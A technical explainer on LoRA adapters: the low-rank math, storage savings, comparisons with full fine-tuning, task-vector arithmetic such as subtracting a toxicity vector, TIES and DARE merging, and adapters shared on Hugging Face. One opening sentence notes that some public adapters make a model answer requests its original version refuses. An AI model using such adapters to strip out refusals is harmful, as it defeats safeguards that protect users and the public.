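# LoRA adapters and public repositories of behaviour-specific task vectors

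## What a LoRA adapter is and why it takes so little space

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way of fine-tuning a large neural network without altering the original network. Training produces a small add-on file, called an adapter, which makes the original model behave like a retrained one when attached. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method for language models in *LoRA* (2021), and it has since become the leading low-compute alternative to retraining a whole model. People also use it with image generators. Public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai hold hundreds of thousands of adapters that anyone can download. Some teach a model a task, while others change how it behaves, for instance by letting it reproduce a real person's likeness or making it answer requests that the original model refuses.

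Adapters spread this easily because they are small, and they are small because LoRA restricts what training may change.

### The storage problem

A language model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in tables called matrices. To process a text, the model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector (a list of numbers) and multiplies that vector by one matrix after another through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which transforms the vector at each position separately and usually holds most of the weights.

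Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, for example to make the model follow instructions or write like one company's support staff. The model that fine-tuning starts from is called the base model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it produces a second model with as many weights as the base model.

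Storing a full copy of the model for each task was an inconvenience with the models of 2019. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A company that wanted one version for summarising conversations and another for turning questions into database queries had to store 350 gigabytes twice. Training needed even more memory, because the usual optimiser also keeps running averages for every weight it adjusts. Hu and colleagues put the memory needed to fully fine-tune GPT-3 at 1.2 terabytes.

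Methods that trained few parameters already existed. One inserted small extra layers into the network and trained only those. Researchers called these layers adapters before the word came to be used for LoRA. A computer has to run the extra layers one after another, which slows the model. Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 21 to 30% on a medium-sized GPT-2 processing one short input at a time. Another method trained a block of artificial tokens placed before the user's text. These tokens used up part of the available input length and were hard to train well.

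### One matrix, step by step

Take a single weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. It turns an input vector x into an output W₀x. Full fine-tuning changes the matrix to W₀ + ΔW, where the weight update ΔW has d × k entries of its own. LoRA keeps W₀ fixed and requires the update to be a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. Whoever runs the training chooses r in advance, usually a small number such as 8 or 16. Training adjusts only the entries of A and B. α is a constant that sets the overall strength of the update.

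Rank is easiest to understand at r = 1. Let B be the column (1, 2, 3) and A the row (4, 0, 5). Their product BA is a 3 × 3 matrix with the rows (4, 0, 5), (8, 0, 10) and (12, 0, 15). Six numbers determine all nine entries, and every row is a multiple of A. Most 3 × 3 matrices don't have this property, so a rank-1 update can make only a narrow range of changes. Multiplying A by an input x gives one number, which measures how far x points in the direction of A, and the update adds B times that number to the output. A rank-8 update does the same with eight row-column pairs. Once r reaches the smaller of d and k, BA can be any d × k matrix.

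Hu and colleagues hypothesized that fine-tuning rarely needs many such pairs, or in their terms, that useful weight updates have a low "intrinsic rank". They based this on a 2020 finding by Aghajanyan and colleagues that a pretrained model still learns efficiently when training can move its weights only within a small random subspace.

LoRA fills A with random numbers and B with zeros before training, so BA is zero and the model starts out identical to the base model. If both matrices started at random, the noise would damage the model before training began. If both started at zero, they would stay there, because the signal for adjusting each matrix is proportional to the other. With only B at zero, B changes on the first step, and changes to A begin to have an effect as B grows.

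The factor α/r keeps the adapter's first update from growing with the rank. BA is a sum of r pieces, each the product of one column of B and the matching row of A, and on the first training step every piece changes by the same amount on average. Without the division by r, a rank-64 adapter would change eight times as much on that step as a rank-8 one. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so someone who has found a good learning rate (the size of each training step) at one rank can mostly keep it at another.

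A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models of about eight billion weights, has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, B and A have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 entries each, or 65,536 in total, which is smaller by a factor of 256. In general, the adapter has r(d + k) entries where the full update has d × k, so for a square matrix the adapter is smaller by a factor of d/(2r). This factor grows with the width of the model and shrinks as the rank increases, until at rank 2,048 in this example the adapter is as large as the full update.

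Because BA has the same shape as W₀, a finished adapter can be used in two ways. The first is to add (α/r)BA to W₀ once and store the result as an ordinary matrix. The model then runs exactly as fast as it did before, which was not possible with older adapter layers, and subtracting (α/r)BA recovers the original weights, up to rounding. The second is to leave W₀ unchanged, compute W₀x and (α/r)BAx separately, and add the two outputs. This takes slightly longer on every input, but it lets one machine with one copy of the base model serve many adapters at once. Merging makes that awkward because every request then goes through the merged adapter.

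### From one matrix to a whole model

For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention query and value matrices in each of the 96 layers, at rank 4. This reduced the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, a factor of roughly 10,000.

The formula above accounts for nearly all of that. Each of these matrices is 12,288 wide, so its adapter has 12,288/8 = 1,536 times fewer weights than the matrix itself. The two adapted matrices hold only a sixth of the weights in a layer, so the saving across the whole layer is 6 × 1,536 = 9,216 times. A hundred customised versions of GPT-3 take about 354 gigabytes (350 gigabytes for the shared base and 35 megabytes for each adapter), while a hundred full copies would take 35 terabytes. The memory needed for training also fell, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

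The factor of 10,000 depends on a very wide model, a very low rank and very few adapted matrices, and most adapters save less. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal adapters on phones, describes a rank-16 adapter on all the main matrices of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The adapter has 17.4 million numbers, about 1% as many as the base model. It happens to take up 35 megabytes, the same as the GPT-3 adapter, although GPT-3 is a hundred times larger than Qwen3-1.7B.

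An adapter takes up little disk space and does not include the base model's weights. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the manual for the company's fine-tuning library, shows the adapter for a 350-million-weight model as two files, a short configuration file and a 6.3-megabyte file of weights. The configuration file names the base model, and according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the loading software uses that name to identify the model the adapter needs.

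### An adapter is a compressed task vector

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave a name to the kind of thing an adapter stores. Take all of a model's weights after fine-tuning on some task, subtract the weights it had before, entry by entry, and the difference is the task vector:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Here θ_pre stands for the pretrained weights, strung out into one long list, and θ_ft for the same list after fine-tuning. Adding τ to the pretrained weights gives back the fine-tuned model. Adding λτ instead, where λ is a coefficient such as 0.5, goes only part of the way. Ilharco and colleagues wanted the definition because one can then add and subtract learned behaviours. (Some papers use "task vector" for a vector of activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. That is a different object.)

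A LoRA adapter is a task vector stored as two thin factors, B and A, for each adapted matrix. No subtraction is needed, because the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights are exactly (α/r)BA on every adapted matrix and zero on every other matrix. A task vector written out in full has as many entries as the model, so the one for a fully fine-tuned GPT-3 would take another 350 gigabytes. People would be unlikely to share files of that size on public websites.

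A LoRA adapter stores a change to a model's weights, so it is useful only with the base model it was trained for. B and A change particular matrices along particular directions. In another model, those directions may carry different information, or the matrices may have different shapes. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) describes this dependency as a key limitation of LoRA, since replacing a base model means retraining or discarding every adapter made for it.

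An adapter for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B does not load on Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers instead of 28, a different type of attention in three-quarters of its layers, and a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens instead of 152,000. The failure is harder to notice when an update keeps the architecture and only trains the weights further, because the old adapter still loads without error. Chen and colleagues tested this by copying adapters they had trained on individual users' film-tagging habits from Qwen3-4B to a later release of the same model. Accuracy was 7.2 percentage points lower than on the original base, results were worse for 18 of the 19 users, and 23% of the previously correct answers changed.

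Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They continued its pretraining on biomedical papers, then product reviews, computer science papers and news, and after each stage attached an adapter trained on the original model. The adapter always performed worse than it had on the original, but always better than no adapter. So an adapter can keep some of its effect on a closely related model, but the fact that it still loads doesn't mean it still works as intended.

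To get round this, *Cross-LoRA* proposes converting adapters directly between model families, without further training. Chen and colleagues instead have the old personalised model answer a set of stored examples, and the phone then trains a new adapter on the new base to give the same answers. For a four-billion-weight model, this took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the phone's battery.

Apple, by contrast, has moved away from adapters. It used to let app developers train them for the language model in its operating systems, and each adapter worked with only one version of that model. The download page for Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* toolkit now lists version 26.0.0 as the last release and as incompatible with version 27 of the operating systems. Someone who asked for an update in a developer forum thread about the *Adapter Training Toolkit* was told, without a reason, that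 Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27.

### What the compression loses

An adapter stores its weight update exactly, so saving it loses nothing. Any loss happens during training, which can only reach updates that r pairs of directions can express. Full fine-tuning might have found a better update outside that set.

In the first tests, in 2021, GPT-3 with an adapter did about as well as, or better than, GPT-3 after full fine-tuning. It scored 73.4 to 74.0% at turning questions into database queries, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning, and about 91.6% against 89.5% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Adapters of rank 1 did about as well as those of rank 64. The tasks were narrow, though, and the benchmarks are now only of historical interest. Hu and colleagues expected a small rank to fall short on harder tasks, such as teaching a model a language that was not in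 its pretraining data.

"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" compared an adapter trained at rank 8 with another trained at rank 64. The two shared their most important direction, and most of the rest looked like noise. The paper also compared an update with the query matrix it modified. Along the update's directions, the original matrix had a strength of only 0.32, against 21.67 along its own strongest directions and 0.02 along random ones. The update had a strength of 6.91, so fine-tuning had amplified something faintly present in the base model about twentyfold. If that is typical, it is less surprising that a few directions are enough.

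Full fine-tuning does not seem to produce low-rank updates on its own. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 study in which Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. They needed 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter to account for 90% of the variation in the full update. Adapters of rank 16 and 64 also performed worse than full fine-tuning. Rank 256 adapters matched it for instruction tuning, where the training data are questions with model answers, but not for continued pretraining.

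The fullest comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, at ranks from 1 to 512. They searched for the best learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning. This mattered because the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so using the same one for both would put one of them at a disadvantage. They compared results by loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the correct next token and is less noisy than a benchmark score.

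On small and medium datasets, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same learning curve and finished at about the same loss. Early in training, the curves for different ranks were so close that Schulman's team worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank setting. Later, the lower ranks fell behind, at a point that depended on the rank, and the team concluded that those adapters had run out of capacity. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly. An adapter given too much data for its capacity therefore trains inefficiently, which is easy to miss if one looks only at whether the model is still improving.

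Parity also depended on which matrices were adapted. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, for simplicity, and many people copied them. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attention-only adapter of rank 256 did worse than an MLP-only adapter of rank 128, although the two are about the same size (250 million and 240 million numbers). Adding attention matrices to the MLP adapter did not improve results further. Thinking Machines Lab recommends adapting all layers, especially the MLP layers.

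Following that advice makes the adapter larger. At rank 256, an adapter on all layers of this model has 700 million parameters, close to a tenth as many as the base model. The 35-megabyte GPT-3 adapter was so small partly because it left out the matrices where this later evidence suggests an adapter helps most.

LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when each training step averaged over a large batch of examples, and raising the rank did not help. Both methods did best with small batches, so this may not matter much in practice. LoRA does take less computation to train. For an N × N matrix, full fine-tuning uses N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the error signal back to the previous layer, and N² to calculate the change to the matrix. LoRA replaces only the last N² with a much smaller number for A and B, so it needs slightly more than two-thirds of the computation.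 Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments with the company's own software, gives the figure as about 67%.

In reinforcement learning of the kind tested here, the model writes its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. Adapters of rank 1 matched full fine-tuning when trained this way on mathematics problems. Schulman's team had expected this because such training provides only about one bit per attempt, right or wrong, whereas supervised training provides a target for every token. One of their runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million numbers in which to store them.

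A newer experiment supports the claim about low ranks, but its accuracy collapsed at high ones. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B on hard mathematics problems at eight ranks. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, 77.3% at rank 32 and 73.1% at rank 64, but only 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning reached 77.3%, with wide variation between runs. Neither larger batches nor more attempts per problem fixed the collapse. However, Thinking Machines Lab had trained the same base model at rank 128 without this problem. Kazakov and Javat used one learning rate and a single pass over the data at every rank, and they acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could change the rank at which accuracy collapses. It seems safest to treat the collapse as specific to their training recipe, but also as a reason not to assume that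 raising the rank is harmless.

The choice of learning rate also decided the result in a study by Alderete and colleagues, who trained 400-million-weight models to flag unsafe prompts and repeated most settings 15 times with different random seeds. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. When they used the same search to choose the learning rate for each method, the gap shrank to within a margin they had set beforehand. They ran that search only on an encoder, a type of model that classifies text, and not on the matching decoder, the type behind chatbots. The best evidence that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on decoders is still the Thinking Machines work.

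Tan, Du and Feng measured the capacity of LoRA adapters in bits in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026). They trained adapters on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so if the trained model predicts one better than chance, the adapter must have stored information about that sequence. On a tiny test model, adapters held between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained number, and full fine-tuning held 3.95. Adapters with higher ranks stored more per number as well as more in total. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also reports a finite capacity that grows with rank.

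At equal size, adapters on MLP matrices stored one and a half times as much as adapters on attention matrices, and on a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, more than four times as much. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because an MLP adapter changes the vector at a position directly, while an attention adapter has to act through averages over earlier positions. The advantage of MLP adapters fits what Thinking Machines Lab saw with real data.

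If those rates carry over to larger models, the 35-megabyte phone adapter, with its 17.4 million numbers, could hold 4 to 7 megabytes of arbitrary information, about as much as the plain text of several long novels. Although that is little compared with the base model, it is a lot for something people think of as a setting or a style.

How much of its training data an adapter keeps depends on how it was trained. Tan and colleagues hid two-digit secrets in the answers of some training examples and trained the same adapter in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning, the adapter stored 92% of the bits in the secrets. With reinforcement learning it stored none, because the model rarely or never produced a secret by chance, so there was nothing to reward. Most adapters that learn from example texts are trained by supervised fine-tuning, so anyone who uploads one trained on private examples may also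 be uploading parts of those examples.

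## Task arithmetic: adding and subtracting learned behaviours

Anyone who has two task vectors for the same model can add them, subtract one from the other or scale them. Ilharco and colleagues tried this in 2022 with fully fine-tuned models rather than adapters, and the resulting models worked often enough that people began to treat fine-tuned weights as reusable parts. This wasn't an obvious result, because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and two changes that each work alone could easily fail when combined.

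They used three operations. Each makes a new vector τ_new, which they multiplied by a coefficient λ and added to the pretrained weights:

θ_new = θ_pre + λτ_new

- Negation uses τ_new = −τ. It moves the model away from its fine-tuned version, and the aim is to remove a skill or behaviour.
- Addition uses τ_new = τ₁ + τ₂ + …, and the aim is one model with several skills.
- Analogy uses τ_new = τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A). If A is to B as C is to D, the result should be good at D without any training on D.

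To choose λ, they tried values between 0 and 1 and kept the one that did best on held-out data.

### Subtracting toxicity from a language model

To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco's team first made it more toxic by fine-tuning it on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 out of 1. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They sampled 1,000 texts from each version and counted how many an automatic classifier rated as toxic. To check that the model could still write, they measured its perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

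| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |

The random vector changed nothing, so the task vector's direction mattered, not just its size. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to give toxic comments a lower probability, removed the toxicity by destroying the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, the most obvious alternative, did slightly worse than subtraction on both measures.

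Perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9 partly because the team chose the largest λ that kept it within 0.5 points of the original. The method worked less well on smaller models. Toxic outputs fell from 4.3% to 1.8% with GPT-2 Medium, but only from 3.7% to 2.5% with GPT-2 Small.

The team ran a similar test on CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies images by matching them to text labels. They fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks, such as reading digits and recognising traffic signs, and subtracted each task vector in turn. With the largest CLIP model, average accuracy on the subtracted task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general set of labelled photos that served as the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but left average accuracy on the eight tasks at 60.9%.

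Results varied widely around the average. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, but accuracy on scenes such as churches and towers fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Subtraction worked best where fine-tuning had raised accuracy most. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that when fine-tuning changes little, the task vector gives no clear direction to reverse. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to remove a behaviour that a model already shows strongly. This is an awkward limitation because people would most like to remove strong unwanted behaviours. GPT-2 Large, by comparison, wrote toxic text less than 5% of the time before subtraction.

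### Adding skills, and borrowing them by analogy

To evaluate addition, the team divided the combined model's accuracy on each task by that of the specialist, the model fine-tuned on that task alone. Models made by adding pairs of the eight CLIP task vectors kept 98.9% of specialist accuracy on average. With all eight available, the best combined model reached 91.2%. A single model trained on all eight datasets together reached 99.4%, but addition needed no training data and no further training.

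The best values of λ, the coefficient that scales each task vector, were usually between 0.3 and 0.5. With two task vectors, λ = 0.5 gives the average of the two fine-tuned models.

Ilharco and colleagues also made an early attempt to reuse models from a public hub. They fine-tuned T5-base, a small Google language model, on four language tasks, then searched Hugging Face and found 427 compatible models whose task vectors might help. Using the best one for each task raised the average score only from 78.1 to 78.6. In another experiment, they downloaded six T5 models and added their task vectors in pairs. The combined models kept 96.7% of the specialist models' performance, but all six came from the same Hugging Face account, so the experiment didn't test combining models from different sources.

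Analogies gave small gains. One experiment classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative without using any labelled Yelp reviews. It started with a task vector from labelled Amazon reviews, added one from training on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracted one from training on unlabelled Amazon text. With the smallest T5 model, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.9%, against 91.1% for a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews. With the largest, which had little room to improve, it rose from 95.0% to 95.1%. Analogies between photos and sketches helped CLIP more, raising accuracy by 3.4 points on average, about as much as collecting and labelling a hundred examples would have.

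### When the sums should work

One requirement is that all the models start from the same pretrained weights. The hidden units inside a network can be in any order, as long as the connections going in and out move with them. Two networks trained separately may therefore compute the same thing with their units in different orders, and averaging their weights mixes units that have nothing to do with each other. Fine-tuning from a shared start keeps the order the same. It also keeps the models close together. In a survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), Song and Zheng give a bound on the damage from averaging two trained models:

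loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (S/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

S measures how sharply the loss can curve. The bound grows with the square of the distance between the models, so averaging is safest after light fine-tuning.

Adding one skill has little effect on others, and a shared starting point doesn't explain why. Ilharco and colleagues found that most pairs of their task vectors were close to orthogonal (at right angles), so moving the model along one barely moves it along the other. The exceptions were related tasks, such as three that all involved reading digits. The team speculated that orthogonality is why the vectors interfere so little. It can't be the full explanation, because two random vectors with millions of entries are almost always close to orthogonal too, and in a nonlinear network even orthogonal changes can affect each other's results.

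Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, proposed a condition on what the model does rather than on its weights. They called it weight disentanglement. For two tasks it requires that:

f(x; θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; θ_pre + λ₁τ₁) for every input x from task 1

Here f is the model's output. The same must hold for task 2 with the roles swapped, and on inputs from neither task the model must behave as it did before fine-tuning, so each task vector affects only inputs from its own task. One can measure how far a model falls short of this by counting how often its prediction on one task changes when the other task vector is added. In CLIP this error was small near the pretrained weights and grew once the coefficients went above 1, which fits the finding that small coefficients work best.

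Earlier work had suggested that fine-tuning might move the weights so little that the network behaves almost like a linear function of them, in which case the effects of two changes would add up. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing CLIP with its linear approximation around the pretrained weights. With the smallest CLIP model, accuracy after adding all eight task vectors dropped from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the ordinary sums do rely on nonlinear effects. When the team fine-tuned the linear approximation itself and added those task vectors, accuracy rose to 76.5%. Across the three model sizes, this training improved addition by up to 5.8 points and let negation remove up to 13.1 points more accuracy.

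Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When the same team fine-tuned networks that started from random weights, the smallest reached 48.5% on single tasks. Adding the resulting task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as before any training.

The definition assumes that tasks have separate inputs, which is reasonable for handwritten digits and satellite photos but less so for behaviours. Toxicity or flattery can appear in a reply to almost anything, so two behaviour vectors will often act on the same inputs, and the relationship between the behaviours then matters.

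Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, proved conditions under which adding and subtracting task vectors works in a one-layer transformer. Each of their tasks is a yes-or-no question whose answer depends on one direction in the input. The cosine between two tasks' directions, s, is zero if the tasks are irrelevant to each other, positive if they are aligned and negative if they conflict. The combined model is θ_pre + τ₁ + λτ₂, where θ_pre is the pretrained weights, τ₁ and τ₂ are the task vectors, and λ scales the second. If s is zero or positive, the model does well on both tasks once λ is at least 1 − s plus a small constant, so aligned tasks need less of the second vector. If s is negative, they found no λ that works for both. A negative λ that isn't too large in magnitude removes the second task and keeps the first if the tasks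 are irrelevant or in conflict, but it can't separate closely aligned tasks.

They illustrated this with a larger image model and coloured digits. Both tasks were to tell odd digits from even ones. In the first, most odd digits were red and most even digits were green.

| Colours in the second task | Best sum: accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 | Best attempt to remove task 2: accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
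| No link to odd or even | 91.8%, 88.4% | 95.0%, 50.3% |
| Same rule as task 1 | 95.6%, 92.5% | 95.2%, 90.5% |
| Opposite rule | 79.5%, 62.5% | 94.2%, 5.0% |

In the second row, the best coefficient for removal was zero, because subtracting any amount made the result worse. In the last row, the model was wrong 95% of the time, as it would be if it kept following the colour rule from the first task. A model that had forgotten how to tell odd from even would be right half the time, so a score this low shouldn't be read as simple forgetting.

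If the same holds for large language models, it is impossible to cleanly subtract a bad behaviour that depends on the same features as a good one. The proofs cover only a very simple model, so this is a reason for caution rather than a firm limit. Li and colleagues also proved that their results still hold when a rank-1 approximation replaces each weight update. Real tasks presumably need a higher rank, but the proof gives some theoretical support for doing the same arithmetic with adapters.

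### TIES and DARE

Adding more task vectors increases the interference between them. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) identified two causes. Most of the changes fine-tuning makes are small and unimportant, but they dilute the important changes made by other models. Models may also push the same weight in opposite directions, so the changes cancel.

TIES ("trim, elect sign and merge") deals with these in three steps. Suppose three models change a weight by +0.8, +0.01 and −0.3. A plain average gives +0.17, which is much smaller than the change the first model's behaviour requires.

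1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest 20% of changes and set the rest to zero. Here the +0.01 becomes zero.
2. Elect a sign: add up the remaining positive and negative changes and keep the sign with the larger total. Here positive wins, by 0.8 to 0.3.
3. Merge: average only the nonzero changes with the winning sign. Here that leaves +0.8.

The result is then multiplied by a coefficient as before.

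On seven language tasks with T5-large, TIES averaged 76.9%, against 73.3% for plain task arithmetic and 88.8% for the separate specialists, so most of the gap remained. With T5-base, TIES beat task arithmetic by only 0.7 points, and it did 3.5 points worse than task arithmetic when there was no held-out data for choosing the settings. In a separate test on eleven tasks, Yadav and colleagues skipped the vote and took the signs from a model trained on all the tasks together. That raised TIES from 66.4% to 72.0%, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1%. Anyone who has the jointly trained model doesn't need to merge, but the result suggests that sign conflicts cause much of the damage.

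DARE ("drop and rescale"), a cruder method introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), deletes a random share p of the changes in a task vector and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.9, it deletes nine changes in ten and makes the others ten times larger. Each change keeps the same expected value, since 0.1 × 10 = 1. Every output of a matrix is a sum over thousands of such changes, so the random errors largely cancel. If two task vectors each lose 90% of their entries, only 1% of the weights still receive a change from both, so the vectors can conflict in far fewer places.

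Yu and colleagues found that they could delete 90%, and sometimes 99%, of the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with little effect on performance. This worked when the weights had moved by less than about 0.002, but failed after continued pretraining had moved them by around 0.03, presumably because larger changes produce larger random errors. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) agrees that random deletion preserves performance but argues that random deletion isn't necessary, because an edit is harmless as long as it is random with respect to how each change affects the loss.

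### Doing the arithmetic with adapters

An adapter stores its weight update as two factors, B and A, and this makes the arithmetic easy to get wrong. (The formulas below leave out the constant α/r, which has to be included when adapters have different settings.)

To subtract a learned behaviour, one reverses the adapter's update BA by flipping the sign of B and leaving A unchanged. Flipping both signs has no effect, because (−B)(−A) = BA. Similarly, multiplying both factors by 0.5 leaves a quarter of the update rather than half.

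Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, repeated the toxicity experiment with an adapter. They trained it for GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then attached it with the sign of its B matrix flipped. Toxic outputs fell from 5.8% to 0.1%, while perplexity rose only from 16.44 to 16.67. When they subtracted a full task vector instead, 2.0% of outputs were toxic and perplexity was 16.94. They suggest that the adapter did better because it changes fewer parameters and so disturbs less of the model.

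They also tried this on Alpaca-LoRA, a chatbot that combines Meta's LLaMA with an adapter for following instructions. They trained the adapter further on toxic replies, calculated how its weights had changed, and subtracted 0.4 times that change from the original adapter's weights. On instructions meant to draw out toxic text, the share of toxic replies fell from 20% to 6%. Helpfulness on normal instructions, scored by GPT-4, fell from 7.87 to 7.63.

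Addition is harder. The correct average of two adapters is the average of their products, ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). It's tempting to average the B matrices and the A matrices separately, since the result has the same shape as the originals. But multiplying those averages gives something else:

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Averaging the factors of two LoRA adapters separately can give a different result from averaging their products. For example, suppose two rank-1 adapters modify a 2 × 2 matrix. In the first, B₁ is the column (1, 0) and A₁ is the row (4, 0), so the product has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 0). In the second, B₂ is the column (0, 1) and A₂ is the row (0, 2), so the product has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 2). The correct average is the average of the products, which has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). Averaging the factors first gives the column (0.5, 0.5) and the row (2,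 1), and their product has the rows (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). Both intended changes are half as large as in the correct average, and the other two entries are nonzero even though they were zero in both adapters.

The new entries come from the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, each of which combines one adapter's input direction with the other's output change. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls these products "chimeric" because their two halves were trained on different data and together match no trained adapter.

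Even so, Zhang and colleagues added adapters factor by factor and got reasonable results. A merged adapter for two language tasks scored 78.7% and 86.3%, compared with 81.2% and 86.8% for the specialists. This may be partly because they usually started both adapters from the same random A. If A₁ and A₂ stayed identical, the cross terms would do no harm, since ½(B₁ + B₂)A is the average of B₁A and B₂A. With different starting values, the benefit of merging was slightly smaller. Adapters that different people train independently will normally start from different values.

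Most of the evidence on how much the cross terms matter comes from federated learning, where hospitals or phones train on their own private data and a server combines the results. *FraQ* (Li and Voigt, 2026) compared methods for combining them on four text classification datasets, each split among the participants in two ways. Averaging the factors did worse than exact addition in seven of the eight cases, by 1.6 to 8.0 percentage points. On every dataset, the gap was larger when the participants' data differed more.

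Two LoRA adapters can be added exactly without writing out the full matrices. Placing B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacking A₁ on top of A₂ gives two larger matrices whose product is B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Adding two rank-r adapters this way gives an adapter of rank up to 2r, and adding n of them gives rank up to nr. Ten rank-16 adapters would make a rank-160 adapter, ten times the size of each. The extra size matters to anyone who wants to keep the sum as a small separate file, but not if the sum is merged into the base model's weights, which stay the same size whatever the rank.

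The usual remedy is to compress the sum with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a list of rank-1 pieces in order of strength, and to keep only the strongest. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) uses this to return to the original rank, and notes that the result is an approximation. The loss depends on how much the adapters overlap. Li and Voigt kept enough pieces to preserve at least 90% of the sum's squared strength, which made the combined adapter 55.5 to 87.3% smaller on a three-billion-weight Llama model. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) avoids the loss by averaging the factors, calculating what this leaves out and adding that to the base model's weights. The sum is then exact, but the base model differs from the copy everyone else has.

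TIES and DARE have the same problem because both work on individual entries of the weight update. Once they set most entries of BA to zero, the result usually can't be written as a thin B times a thin A. Someone who uses them on the full updates has to merge the result into the base model, store a much larger file, or compress it again and lose some of the precision the trimming was meant to protect.

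## Two tests of the adapters on Hugging Face

Researchers who add and subtract task vectors have mostly trained the models themselves, so they know the data and can keep the training settings similar. People who download public adapters usually know much less about how they were trained. In 2026, two teams tested adapters that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. One team merged them to see whether they help with new tasks, and the other checked whether they fit the model a user would attach them to.

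### What the hub holds and what uploaders write down

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in autumn 2026, about 70% more than the 1.86 million that *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted in August 2025. The 2026 figure includes both adapters and full models. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of LoRA adapters in the hundreds of thousands.

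An adapter's configuration file lists its rank, its scaling constant, the matrices it changes and the name of its base model. That is enough to run the adapter, but the file doesn't describe the training data or how well the adapter works. Uploaders are supposed to explain those things in a model card, a page of text and tags that accompanies the files, but many don't. One adapter's card from May 2026 is the blank Hugging Face template, with "More Information Needed" where the developer's name should be.

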